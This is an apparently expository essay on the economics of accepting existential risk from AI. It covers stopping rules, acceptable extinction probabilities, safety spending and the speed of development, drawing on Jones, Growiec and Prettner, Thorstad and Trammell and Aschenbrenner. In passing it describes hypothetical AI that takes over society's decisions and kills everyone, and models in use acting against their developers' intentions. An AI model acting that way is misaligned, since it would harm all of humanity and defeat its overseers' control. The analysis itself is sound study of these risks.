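The poor islanders should accept a 33 percent chance of extinction and the rich ones only 9.5 percent. Each well adds the same heat and the same danger on both islands, but the danger threatens everything the islanders have. Four wells make life five times as valuable for the poor but only 1.5 times as valuable for the rich, too small a gain to justify a one-in-three chance of losing everything.

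If each well also carries a starting hazard of 0.15, then H = 0.15x + 0.025x². On the rich island, the first well raises the value of everything by an eighth, or 0.125, which is less than the hazard it adds, so the optimum is zero wells. On the poor island, the first well would double the value of life, so the poor should still drill three, at a 49 percent risk. It can therefore be right to ban a technology in a rich society and use it heavily in a poor one, even when the dangers are the same.

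The best number of wells depends on how much people have relative to what the activity adds. If the rich island had twice as many people, and each gained as much from every well, V would double at every level, but V′/V and the best number of wells would stay the same. Similarly, a longer future makes extinction worse, but it makes the wells better in the same proportion if they would heat every later generation too. A longer future lowers the best number of wells only if their benefits end sooner than the future the wells put at risk.

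### The dead-anyway effect

Most societies face several dangers at once, and it isn't obvious whether a society that something else may destroy should be more or less careful with a new activity. Economists have studied a similar question about individuals. They ask whether a man who has to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver should pay more to remove one bullet beforehand if the gun holds four bullets or if it holds one.

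Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, argue that a rational person forced to play Russian roulette should pay more to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only bullet. People tend to value removing the only bullet more, since that makes them safe. Either removal raises the person's chance of living by one in six. But with three bullets left he still has an even chance of dying, in which case the money he spent would have been worth less to him anyway. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the dead-anyway effect.

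The survival-times-value form shows the size of the effect. Suppose the man has $60,000, that money is worthless to him once he is dead, and that his well-being while alive is proportional to his wealth. Removing one of four bullets raises his chance of survival from 2/6 to 3/6. He would pay up to $20,000 for that, because 3/6 of $40,000 equals 2/6 of $60,000. Removing the only bullet raises his chance from 5/6 to 1. He would pay only up to $10,000 for that, because a certain $50,000 equals 5/6 of $60,000.

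When a government spends other people's money on safety, Pratt and Zeckhauser want it to correct for this effect. A man who will probably die may gladly spend all he has on a small chance of a cure, but taxpayers who expect to live lose money that still matters to them. If people with equal wealth bargained before knowing which of them would be in danger, they would want each public dollar to buy the same reduction in risk wherever it went. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (Breyer and Felder, 2002) traces the effect to missing markets for annuities and life insurance, and Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that if such markets are complete and fair, total willingness to pay no longer depends on how a risk is spread.

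Neither remedy works for extinction. Everyone bears the risk, so there are no safe taxpayers whose money needs protecting, and no insurer would survive to pay a claim. A society with a 50% chance of survival really should give up more to raise that chance by one percentage point than a society that is nearly safe.

### Background risk

A society in danger from one source should be more careful about the others if the dangers are like bullets in one gun, but not if they are like bullets in separate guns. Suppose the man faces two guns, one with a single bullet and another with three. Removing the single bullet multiplies his chance of survival by 6/5, whatever the second gun holds. He would therefore pay $10,000 to remove it, the same amount as if the second gun did not exist.

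The island works the same way. Let K be the cumulative hazard from a tsunami that has nothing to do with drilling. Welfare becomes

W(x) = e^(−K) e^(−H(x)) V(x)

and since e^(−K) multiplies W by the same number at every level, it cancels from the condition for the best one. If the tsunami has an even chance of killing everyone on the rich island, welfare at two wells falls from 9.05 to 4.52, but two wells are still best. The islanders are less likely to live to enjoy a third well, and they also have less to lose from an eruption, in the same proportion. "We may all die of something else" is therefore no argument for drilling more, and no argument for drilling less.

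Independent dangers can still matter when people decide where to direct a fixed effort on safety. Cutting the larger of two dangers by one percentage point improves the overall chance of survival more than cutting the smaller one by the same amount. But the philosopher Adam Elga acknowledges that the difference is modest when people have a better than 90 percent chance of surviving each danger.

The cancellation depends on the activity leaving the other danger alone. Suppose the wells also power pumps and sirens, and each well lowers the cumulative hazard from the tsunami by 0.06. The condition becomes

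V′/V + 0.06 = H′

and the best number of wells on the rich island rises from two to three. This new benefit doesn't shrink as people grow richer, as V′/V does. For a very rich society almost nothing else counts, and the activity is worth doing only if it removes more hazard than it creates. AI that could prevent pandemics would have this kind of benefit, but only to the extent that it actually lowered the risk of extinction from them. The size of the pandemic risk would not be enough.

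A danger can also make people poorer without killing them. Suppose a storm has an even chance of reducing V₀ on the rich island from 8 to 1 but would spare the people and the wells. On average, the islanders then have less to lose from an eruption, while a well still adds as much as before. The best number of wells again rises from two to three, this time because the islanders can expect to be poorer.

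### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) models catastrophes that leave survivors, such as epidemics and nuclear terrorism. These can strike repeatedly, and each strike permanently cuts consumption. Society can avert any of them by giving up a fixed share of its consumption.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a known future date. Society would give up 33 percent of its consumption to avert one if it were the only threat, and 40 percent if the other were still coming, because people who expect to be poorer feel each loss more. But it would give up only 60 percent to avert both, less than the sum of two 40 percent payments. Suppose averting each one costs 35 percent. Either project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, yet society does best to avert one and accept the other, because paying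 for the first leaves it too poor for the second to be worth the cost.

Choosing the best project first and then looking for the next best can also miss the best plan. In another example, averting one catastrophe is worth half of consumption and costs a third, while averting each of two smaller ones is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. If society could avert only one, it should choose the large one. Averting all three would be better than averting the large one alone, but the best plan is to avert the two small ones and leave the large one. Martin and Pindyck's explanation is that "benefits add but costs multiply" when both are in units of utility.

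Martin and Pindyck then try rough figures for seven real dangers. At a moderate level of risk aversion, society should avert five of them and accept earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. At a higher level, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. They stress that several of the inputs are guesses, so these lists are much less reliable than the finding that the right choice depends on the whole set of dangers. The one exception to that finding is logarithmic utility, where a 10 percent loss of consumption hurts the rich and the poor equally. In that case, society can judge each catastrophe separately.

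Only part of this carries over to extinction. Background risk made the first catastrophe more worth averting because it left survivors poorer. Independent extinction risks leave no survivors, and they cancel, as in the example of the two guns. But the costs of reducing them still interact. A society that gives up a large share of its income by limiting AI has less left for preventing pandemics, and each further sacrifice hurts it more. The two decisions are also linked if AI would have made pandemics less likely. An estimate of what a limit on AI is worth can therefore be wrong if it leaves out the other dangers that society is paying to reduce, even when every figure in it is right.

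### High risk in every later century

Background risk that continues for centuries also makes the future shorter. Thorstad (2023) drew an unexpected conclusion from this in *High risk, low reward*: people who think existential risk is very high should value reducing it less than they usually do. In his simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, each century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

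v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent per century, and nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose people can halve the risk in this century alone. If the risk is 20 percent, halving it raises their chance of survival by ten percentage points. Surviving this century is worth 5v in total, so the gain is 0.5v. If the risk is 2 percent, halving it raises their chance of survival by only one point, but surviving is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.5v. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth ten times as much when the risk is 2 percent.

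In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad makes a related criticism of calculations that use cumulative risk in place of risk per period. According to an online *Summary* of his argument, even a one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in the chance of a catastrophe before the Earth becomes less habitable would require bringing the risk down to nearly one in a million per century. The probability curve is so flat over millions of centuries that making one century safe hardly changes the total risk.

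This is consistent with the finding that background risk cancels, because the two results make different assumptions about how long the benefits last. Suppose an activity would make life 10 percent better in this century only. With a background risk of 20 percent per century, that gain justifies an added extinction risk of about 2 percent. With a background risk of 0.1 percent, it justifies only 0.01 percent, because the activity endangers a much longer future. If the improvement would last as long as humanity does, the justified risk is about 9 percent in both cases. So high background risk is a reason to tolerate more danger from AI only to the extent that AI's benefits would come early and then end.

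The obvious reply to Thorstad is that risk may not stay high. Many people who think it is high now also believe in a "time of perils", after which humanity becomes much safer. In Thorstad's table, if a risk of 20 percent lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.01 percent, a one-tenth cut in this century's risk is worth 160 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only three. Someone who gave the two-century version a one-in-ten chance would still value the cut at 16 centuries or more, so Thorstad's conclusion holds only if we are nearly confident that no such drop is coming.

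Thorstad answers that the reasons for expecting a drop are weak. He argues that hopes of humanity growing wiser are vague, and that greater wisdom could hardly reduce risk by the huge factor required. He takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's model more seriously. In it, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, until risk falls towards zero. A reader of Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* similarly argued that people will put more and more resources into not dying as they grow richer. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the dangers that worry people most come from new technology. He also objects that countries may leave the safety spending to one another. These are good reasons to doubt that risk will fall by itself, but they don't make a permanent 20 percent risk likely.

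He leaves out the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, saying that it raises too many questions for one paper. In his model, that argument could justify very large risks. If the alternative were a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century forever, an AI system that immediately cut the risk to 0.1 percent would be worth launching even at a 99.6 percent chance of extinction, because surviving the launch would raise the expected length of the future from four centuries to nearly a thousand. But if humanity would reach the same safety without AI after two more dangerous centuries, the highest justified risk falls to 36 percent, which is the chance of extinction during those two centuries.

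## How much existential risk are AI's benefits worth?

The best number of wells on the volcanic island depended on how much each one improved the islanders' lives. For AI, the benefit economists have studied most is faster growth, and extra income matters less to people who already have plenty. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) calculated how much existential risk that growth could justify.

### A rule for when to stop

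In the working paper's first model, the activity level is T, the number of years that society runs an advanced AI system. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and humanity faces a hazard rate δ of extinction. Society then switches the AI off permanently. By then, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability of survival is e^(−δT). To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that society faces the whole risk at once and, if it survives, enjoys the final level of consumption forever.

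Write u(c) for the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from a year of life at consumption c, and count being dead as zero. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

W(T) = e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT)) · N/ρ

The factor N/ρ is the same for every T, so neither the size of the population nor the discount rate affects the best one. The rest is survival times value, so at the best T the proportional gain from another year equals the hazard. Another year adds gc to consumption and therefore u′(c)gc to utility, which gives

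u′(c)gc / u(c) = δ

Jones rearranges this as

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)c)

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) turns a year of life into dollars, and dividing by c turns the dollars into years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States. A typical American estimate values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million, or $250,000 a year, which is about six times consumption per person of around $40,000.

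Another year of AI therefore raises consumption by a fraction g but carries a chance δ of losing lives worth v times what people consume. With v at 6 and growth at 10 percent, the AI is worth using only if 6δ is less than 10 percent, so the hazard must be below about 1.67 percent a year. As people get richer, v rises, and they should stop using the AI when v reaches g/δ.

How fast v rises depends on the curvature of utility. Jones uses CRRA utility, a standard function in which one number, γ, sets how fast extra consumption loses value:

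u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1

The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead, and Jones chooses it so that v is 6 today. If consumption c is set to 1 today, then v is 6 + ln c under log utility (γ = 1) and 7c − 1 when γ is 2.

At 10 percent growth and a hazard of 1 percent a year, society should stop using AI when v reaches 10. Under log utility, that requires ln c to rise by 4, so consumption must grow to 55 times today's level. This takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent risk. When γ is 3, society should stop after 2.4 years, at a 2 percent risk. If the hazard is 2 percent a year, society should stop when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, it should not use AI at all, whatever γ is.

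### Why a slightly more dangerous AI should never run

The best length of use shrinks smoothly as the hazard rate rises. Under log utility and 10 percent growth, the stopping rule simplifies to T = 1/δ − 60, which gives 40 years of use at a hazard rate of 1 percent. The best length reaches zero at 1.67 percent, so at 2 percent it is best not to use AI at all.

| Hazard per year | Best use, log utility | Total risk | Best use, γ = 2 | Total risk |
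|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years | 50% | 11 years | 5% |
| 1% | 40 years | 33% | 4.5 years | 4% |
| 1.25% | 20 years | 22% | 2.5 years | 3% |
| 1.5% | 7 years | 10% | 11 months | 1% |
| 2% | none | 0% | none | 0% |

The interior and corner solutions also give similar expected welfare. When γ is 2 and the hazard is 1 percent, running the AI for the best length of time raises expected welfare by only 1.4 percent over never running it. The risk offsets most of the extra well-being from higher consumption, and a small error in δ, g or v is enough to eliminate the rest.

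Jones calls the hazard rates of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up", so it matters how much welfare society would lose by acting on a wrong estimate. Suppose utility is logarithmic and society runs the AI for 40 years because it believes the hazard is 1 percent. If the true figure is 2 percent, expected welfare is 25 percent lower than if the AI had never run. If society instead never runs an AI whose hazard is 1 percent, it misses a 12 percent gain.

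Herzog (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, estimates the probability of "normal" AI risks, those short of extinction, at 0.002 to 0.006 percent by 2100. Multiplying this by 8 billion lives at $9 million each gives an expected cost of $1.44 trillion to $4.32 trillion. But he derives the probability from forecasts of American productivity growth, which contain no information about how often AI causes catastrophes, so his estimate can't replace Jones's invented rates.

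Jones's stopping model also leaves out growth without AI. In a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Tom Houlden added 2 percent growth in the years after society switches the AI off. With nearly logarithmic utility and a 1 percent hazard, the optimal period of AI use fell from 37 years to 15. It fell because the AI now adds eight percentage points of growth instead of ten, and because it endangers a future that would have been richer even without it.

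Houlden then added the option of waiting before switching the AI on, so that researchers could make it safer. In one version, a six-month pause lowers the hazard from 1 percent a year to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause's effect on the value of the future ranged from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.27 percent, depending on his other assumptions. He at first found that the best length of pause was often zero. In 2025 he reported that his code had settled on local peaks instead of finding the best length overall, and that corrected code finds some pauses worth making.

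### A single gamble

Jones's second model avoids δ as a yearly rate. Society decides once whether to launch AI, and if it does, everyone dies immediately with some probability. Jones calculates the highest probability at which launching is still worthwhile:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

where U is the discounted well-being of everyone who will ever live, provided that the launch goes well. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows at 10 percent or becomes infinite at once, the extreme case that economists call a singularity. In some versions AI also halves the death rate.

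| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1 percent risk, because utility is bounded. The utility function is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, which equals 6 at today's consumption (c = 1) and cannot exceed 7. Infinite consumption would therefore make each year of life only a sixth better than it is now. Ordinary growth of 2 percent would close half of that gap within 35 years. AI would mostly bring this improvement sooner, while risking the six-sevenths of maximum utility that people already have.

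If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and he notes that much of the economic literature uses values of γ above 1. This implication is a good reason to distrust log utility here, although it doesn't show that any particular value above 1 is right.

### Why longer lives escape diminishing returns

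Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent when γ is 2, far more than infinite consumption does. An extra dollar is worth less the more dollars someone has, but in Jones's model an extra year of life is worth as much as the year before it. Jones describes longer life as "in the same units" as existential risk because both change how many years people live, and the diminishing marginal utility of consumption applies to neither.

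A rough calculation shows that longer lives account for most of the acceptable risk. Jones discounts the future at 2 percent a year, one percentage point of which comes from the death rate. A steady stream of well-being is then worth 50 times its yearly amount. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5 percent, which raises the stream's worth to 67 times. Society could therefore accept a 25 percent risk for the longer lives alone, since a 75 percent chance of 67 is worth about 50. Adding faster growth raises that only to 29 percent.

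This makes the medical benefits of AI the most important assumption in the model. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. A launch that risky would be too dangerous to justify by consumption gains alone when γ is 2 or 3, but easily worth it if AI also halved the death rate.

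Jones argues that an AI able to raise growth to 10 percent would surely also produce medical advances. That seems likely, but halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in his model, and he doesn't claim to have evidence for that figure. If ordinary research would halve the death rate 50 years later than AI would, the acceptable risk for longer lives alone falls from 25 percent to about 16 percent. And if a narrower and safer AI system could find the same cures, those cures would be no reason to launch the dangerous one.

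### How bad is death compared with poverty?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar model and reach a much stricter answer. They consider an AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people and takes over society's main decisions. If its goals fit human flourishing, growth rises to as much as 40 percent a year, and if they don't, everyone dies at once. At 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, Growiec and Prettner find that society should accept a 45 percent risk of extinction under log utility, 0.28 percent when γ is 1.5 and about 0.001 percent when γ is 2.

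The difference from Jones comes mainly from the zero point for death. A utility function only shows how much better one level of consumption is than another, so an economist has to decide separately where death belongs on the scale. Jones sets the zero point using evidence on how much people pay to avoid small risks of dying. Growiec and Prettner set it at subsistence, the least a person needs to stay alive, so that life at that level is worth no more than death.

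Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which would put subsistence at around a dollar a year. Nearly everyone's utility is then so far above zero, and so close to its ceiling, that growth can add almost nothing. When γ is 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. If we set this value, v, to 6 and keep everything else the same, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Their finding that society should tolerate almost no risk therefore depends on an implausibly high value of life, at least when γ is between 1 and 2.

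Jones's choice has the opposite problem. When γ is 2, his function 7 − 1/c is negative whenever c is below one-seventh, which implies that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death. When γ is 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Many people live on less than that and clearly want to go on living. The error matters little for estimating how much Americans gain from becoming richer than they already are, since that calculation never uses the bottom of the curve, but it means the function can't be applied to the whole world.

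Growiec and Prettner also study a hazard that keeps rising as people consume more. They find that when γ is 1.5 or 2, society should practically never build an AI that poses this hazard. In their model, society must either accept the AI permanently or refuse it, because they expect an AI takeover to be irreversible. Jones's model lets society run the AI for a few good years and then stop. If society can switch the AI off, some use could still be best even with a rising hazard, provided that the hazard starts low enough.

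### Discounting and future generations

A longer future gave the islanders a reason to drill less only if the benefits of the wells would end first. In the single gamble, AI's benefits also fade when γ is above 1, because ordinary growth gradually catches up with whatever AI can do for consumption. A lower discount rate gives the future more weight and so lowers the acceptable risk. When Jones cuts the effective discount rate from 2 percent to 0.55 percent, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at a γ of 2. The acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does.

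If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. Later generations would live longer too, so a society that cares more about them gains more from the lower death rate. But much of the increase comes from Jones's assumption that the number of births per person stays constant. A lower death rate then makes the population grow faster forever, and with very little discounting those extra people account for most of the total welfare. In another example, he fixes the number of births per year and doesn't discount at all. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population once, and the acceptable risk is at most 50 percent. People who care about existing lives but are indifferent to creating new ones would accept less than a 91 percent risk.

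Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient society would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their results support this for log utility, where the acceptable risk at 30 percent growth rises from 34 to 88 percent as the discount rate falls from 5 to 0.2 percent. Log utility has no upper limit, so the extra consumption from AI continues to add to utility indefinitely. But when γ is 1.5, the acceptable risk falls from 0.28 to 0.08 percent over the same range of discount rates, as in Jones's model.

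Discounting has a more troubling effect when extinction comes late. At a discount rate of 3 percent and a γ of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner find that society should accept an AI that is certain to kill everyone, as long as it does so no sooner than 196 years after taking over. Discounting a loss at that rate over 196 years reduces it to 0.28 percent of its original value, so certain extinction then counts about the same as a 0.28 percent chance of extinction today. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has reason to use a lower discount rate, but then the benefits of AI have to last a very long time to justify any danger.

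### Rich and poor

Jones expects poor people and poor countries to be more willing to gamble on AI than rich ones, for the same reason that the poor islanders should drill more wells. When γ is 2, v is 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much as the average American, so an AI that delivers 10 percent growth is worth switching on if the hazard is below 4 percent a year. For someone who consumes twice the average, v is 13 and the limit is about 0.8 percent.

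Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, however, so the decision affects everyone. The model also assumes that consumption grows at the same rate for everyone. If most of the gains went to people who own AI companies, the poor would face the same danger for much less benefit, and their willingness to gamble would not be a reason to launch. Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that their careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk. The developers' willingness to go ahead is therefore poor evidence that the risk is worth taking for everyone else.

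### Is extinction worse than the deaths of everyone alive?

In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance that everybody dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people regard extinction as worse, and that taking their view would lower the acceptable risk.

There are good reasons to treat extinction as worse than the sum of the individual deaths. After 10 percent of people have died, the survivors can have children, look after what the dead valued and remember them. Growiec and Prettner add that people may have evolved to fear a shared risk more, because a species can replace individual losses through reproduction but can't recover from losing everyone at once. They suggest allowing for this by raising the discount rate. That seems to be the wrong correction for immediate extinction,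 because in their own results, raising the rate from 1 to 3 percent increases the acceptable risk when γ is 1.5.

An alternative is to count extinction as worse than the loss of well-being it causes. If it is twice as bad, every acceptable risk in the single gamble falls by half, so the acceptable risk for growth and longer lives drops from 29 percent to 14.5 percent. The objection matters most for high acceptable risks like this one, because they come from trading a risk of extinction against many separate deaths.

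### Spending money to lower the risk

Society may be able to make AI safer instead of using less of it. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that developers will build AI and calculates how much society should spend on reducing the danger. He models a one-time risk of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years. Each dollar spent on safety lowers that risk by less than the dollar before, and people weigh the reduction against the consumption they give up.

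If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, although he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

In his baseline, Jones assumes that the risk is 1 percent, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of that removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Optimal spending falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5 percent. It rises to 29.5 percent if people value a future generation as large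 as the present one.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

These figures don't fit the basic argument. Over ten years, 15.8 percent of GDP comes to about $134,000 per person, but lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones's draft, labelled version 0.5, appears to measure the value of life in years of income but income in ten-year periods, which makes safety spending look ten times as valuable as it is.

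With both in the same units and his other baseline assumptions unchanged, the best amount to spend is zero at a risk of 1 percent. Spending is worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4 percent, and at 5 percent society should spend around 8 percent of GDP a year. If people value the next generation as in his example, they should spend nearly 3 percent of GDP a year even at a risk of 1 percent. The case for spending is therefore still strong, but only if the risk is higher than his baseline assumes, people give some weight to future generations, or safety research is more effective.

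Growiec and Prettner find that even under log utility, society should give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds because they assume that AI makes consumption grow by 30 percent a year, which would return people to their original level of consumption in about seven years. The figure describes how much a society with a successful AI could give up, so it shouldn't be applied to society today.

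Herzog reaches a different answer about how much to spend on protection. In his basic model, the utility of AI use is concave and its risk is convex, so the best intensity of use lies between zero and the maximum. He then adds insurance against existential risk and finds that society should buy either none or the maximum. He takes this as support for banning the most dangerous applications while regulating the others lightly or not at all. But his equations assume that every unit of insurance costs the same and gives the same protection, so if the first unit is worth buying, the last one is too. The all-or-nothing result comes from that assumption and would hold for any danger, not only extinction. Jones assumes diminishing returns, which seem more realistic for safety research, so he usually finds that the best amount is in between.

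Safety spending can replace a limit on AI only if it lowers the risk enough to make launching worthwhile. Suppose the risk is 10 percent and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. When γ is 2 and AI raises growth but does not lengthen lives, the remaining 5 percent exceeds the acceptable 4.9 percent, so society should not launch however much it spends. If AI also halved the death rate, launching would be worthwhile even at a 10 percent risk, and safety spending would add to its value. As a rough test, a safety measure that costs 1 percent of a year's GDP, or $850 per person, is worth paying for if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.0085 percentage points.

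## Does faster development add risk or only bring it forward?

In Jones's models, a society that switches AI off is safe from then on. But a society that stopped developing new technology would still have to live indefinitely with nuclear weapons and laboratories that can make new viruses. If staying at the current level of technology is dangerous too, slowing down could raise the total risk. Let x now be g, the speed of technological advance, where g = 0.02 means technology improves by 2 percent a year.

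### State risk and transition risk

State risk builds up for as long as society stays at a given level of technology. Two countries with nuclear missiles run some risk of war every year, however long ago they built them. Transition risk comes from each advance to a new level, such as switching on a new kind of AI system whose behaviour nobody can predict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in 2014, and some economists call transition risk "step risk". *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. A model in use creates state risk, because the longer it is used, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model adds transition risk.

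To compare speeds fairly, we have to count the risk per unit of progress, because a slower society takes longer to make the same progress. We define one unit of progress as an improvement in technology by a factor of about 2.7. At speed g this takes 1/g years, or 50 years at 2 percent and 10 years at 10 percent.

If state risk is a hazard of h per year and progress advances at g units per year, each unit of progress carries a cumulative hazard of h/g, so doubling the speed halves that hazard.

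Transition risk may be proportional to the speed of development, g, with a yearly hazard of kg. A unit of progress takes 1/g years, so it carries a risk of kg × 1/g = k at any speed. For example, a hundred experiments that each have the same chance of ending in disaster are as dangerous over ten years as over fifty. If so, faster development only brings the risk forward.

Transition risk could also be convex in speed. If the yearly hazard at speed g is cg², doubling the speed quadruples the hazard but halves the time, so the risk per unit of progress, cg, doubles. This could happen if laboratories that run many experiments at once have less time to check each one, or start the next before they have learned from the last.

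### The speed with the least risk

With state risk and convex transition risk together, the cumulative hazard per unit of progress is

R(g) = h/g + cg

The slope is −h/g² + c, which is zero when

g = √(h/c)

If h is 0.001 and c is 0.1, the safest speed is √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percent a year.

| Speed | Hazard per year | State risk per unit of progress | Transition risk per unit of progress | Total |
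|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10% | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 |
| 5% | 0.13% | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.20% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 20% | 0.50% | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 50% | 2.60% | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.052 |

Accelerating from 2 to 10 percent nearly doubles the annual hazard but cuts the total hazard by more than half. People living through the change would see the danger rise and could easily conclude that accelerating was a mistake.

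Even before counting any economic benefit, the safest speed is neither zero nor the maximum, because it balances one danger against another. Counting the benefits of growth can move the best speed above the safest one but not below it, since a society that advances at 5 percent is both poorer and in more danger than one that advances at 10 percent. Above 10 percent, faster progress comes with more risk. Advancing at 20 percent adds 0.005 to the cumulative hazard but delivers the same progress in five years instead of ten, and whether that is worth it depends on how much people value extra consumption compared with survival.

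This reasoning assumes that people care about the whole period of progress. Over the next ten years alone, the risk is about 1 percent at the slow speed and 2 percent at the fast one, so someone who cares little about later decades might prefer to go slowly. In slides from January 2025, the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term can justify slowing technology in this case.

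The safest speed also depends on the numbers in the example. If c were 10 instead of 0.1, the safest speed would be 1 percent a year. If h were zero, the safest speed would be zero, as in Jones's models. If transition risk were only proportional to speed, faster would always be safer. Nobody has measured c, so we can't use the formula to determine whether the world is now moving too slowly or too quickly. Frontier AI also advances much faster than technology as a whole, so it could be above its own safest speed while the rest of the economy is below its own.

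### Why standing still can be fatal

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, they argue, technological development involves no trade-off between consumption and safety. They add that convex transition risk can make the safest rate finite, but that the rate stays positive as long as there is any state risk. This last passage is from the December 2025 text, as reproduced in *Strategy* (2026) by the business blog 2PM.

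The previous year's version of the same paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), begins with state risk alone. The hazard rate can rise or fall in any way as technology advances, as long as it is never zero. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. A society that moves faster spends less time at every level, so its cumulative risk is lower if the total is finite. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary acceleration does not change that.

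If a society stops developing technology forever, its yearly risk of catastrophe stays constant and above zero, so it is certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if this were repeated enough times, one of them would presumably end in disaster.

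At a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, catastrophe is eventually certain, but the expected wait is a thousand years. If catastrophe is certain at any speed, faster development cannot make it more likely but can make it happen much sooner, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge. The argument for speed is therefore strongest if advanced technology leads to a safe state.

### The existential-risk Kuznets curve

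Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect safety for an economic reason. They argue that existential risk could follow the same path as pollution on an environmental Kuznets curve, rising as a poor country industrialises and falling once its people are rich enough to pay for clean air.

In their model, technology A sets the most that people could consume. Society keeps a share s of this and gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky production or paying for services such as pandemic detection. The yearly hazard is

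δ = δ̄ · A^α · s^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

where δ̄ is a constant. New technology raises the hazard if s stays the same, but society can more than offset this by spending all the extra output on safety. A planner with CRRA utility chooses s over time to maximise expected discounted welfare.

At first people are poor and consumption is precious, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner starts to give up consumption, C, until one more percent of it is worth exactly as much as the safety it would cost:

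C^(1−γ) = β · δ · V

where V is the value of the future. When γ is above 1, the left side shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while V approaches a ceiling. The hazard must therefore shrink towards zero as well, and it does so fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls too slowly, and when γ is below 1, it settles at a positive level. Humanity thus has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1.

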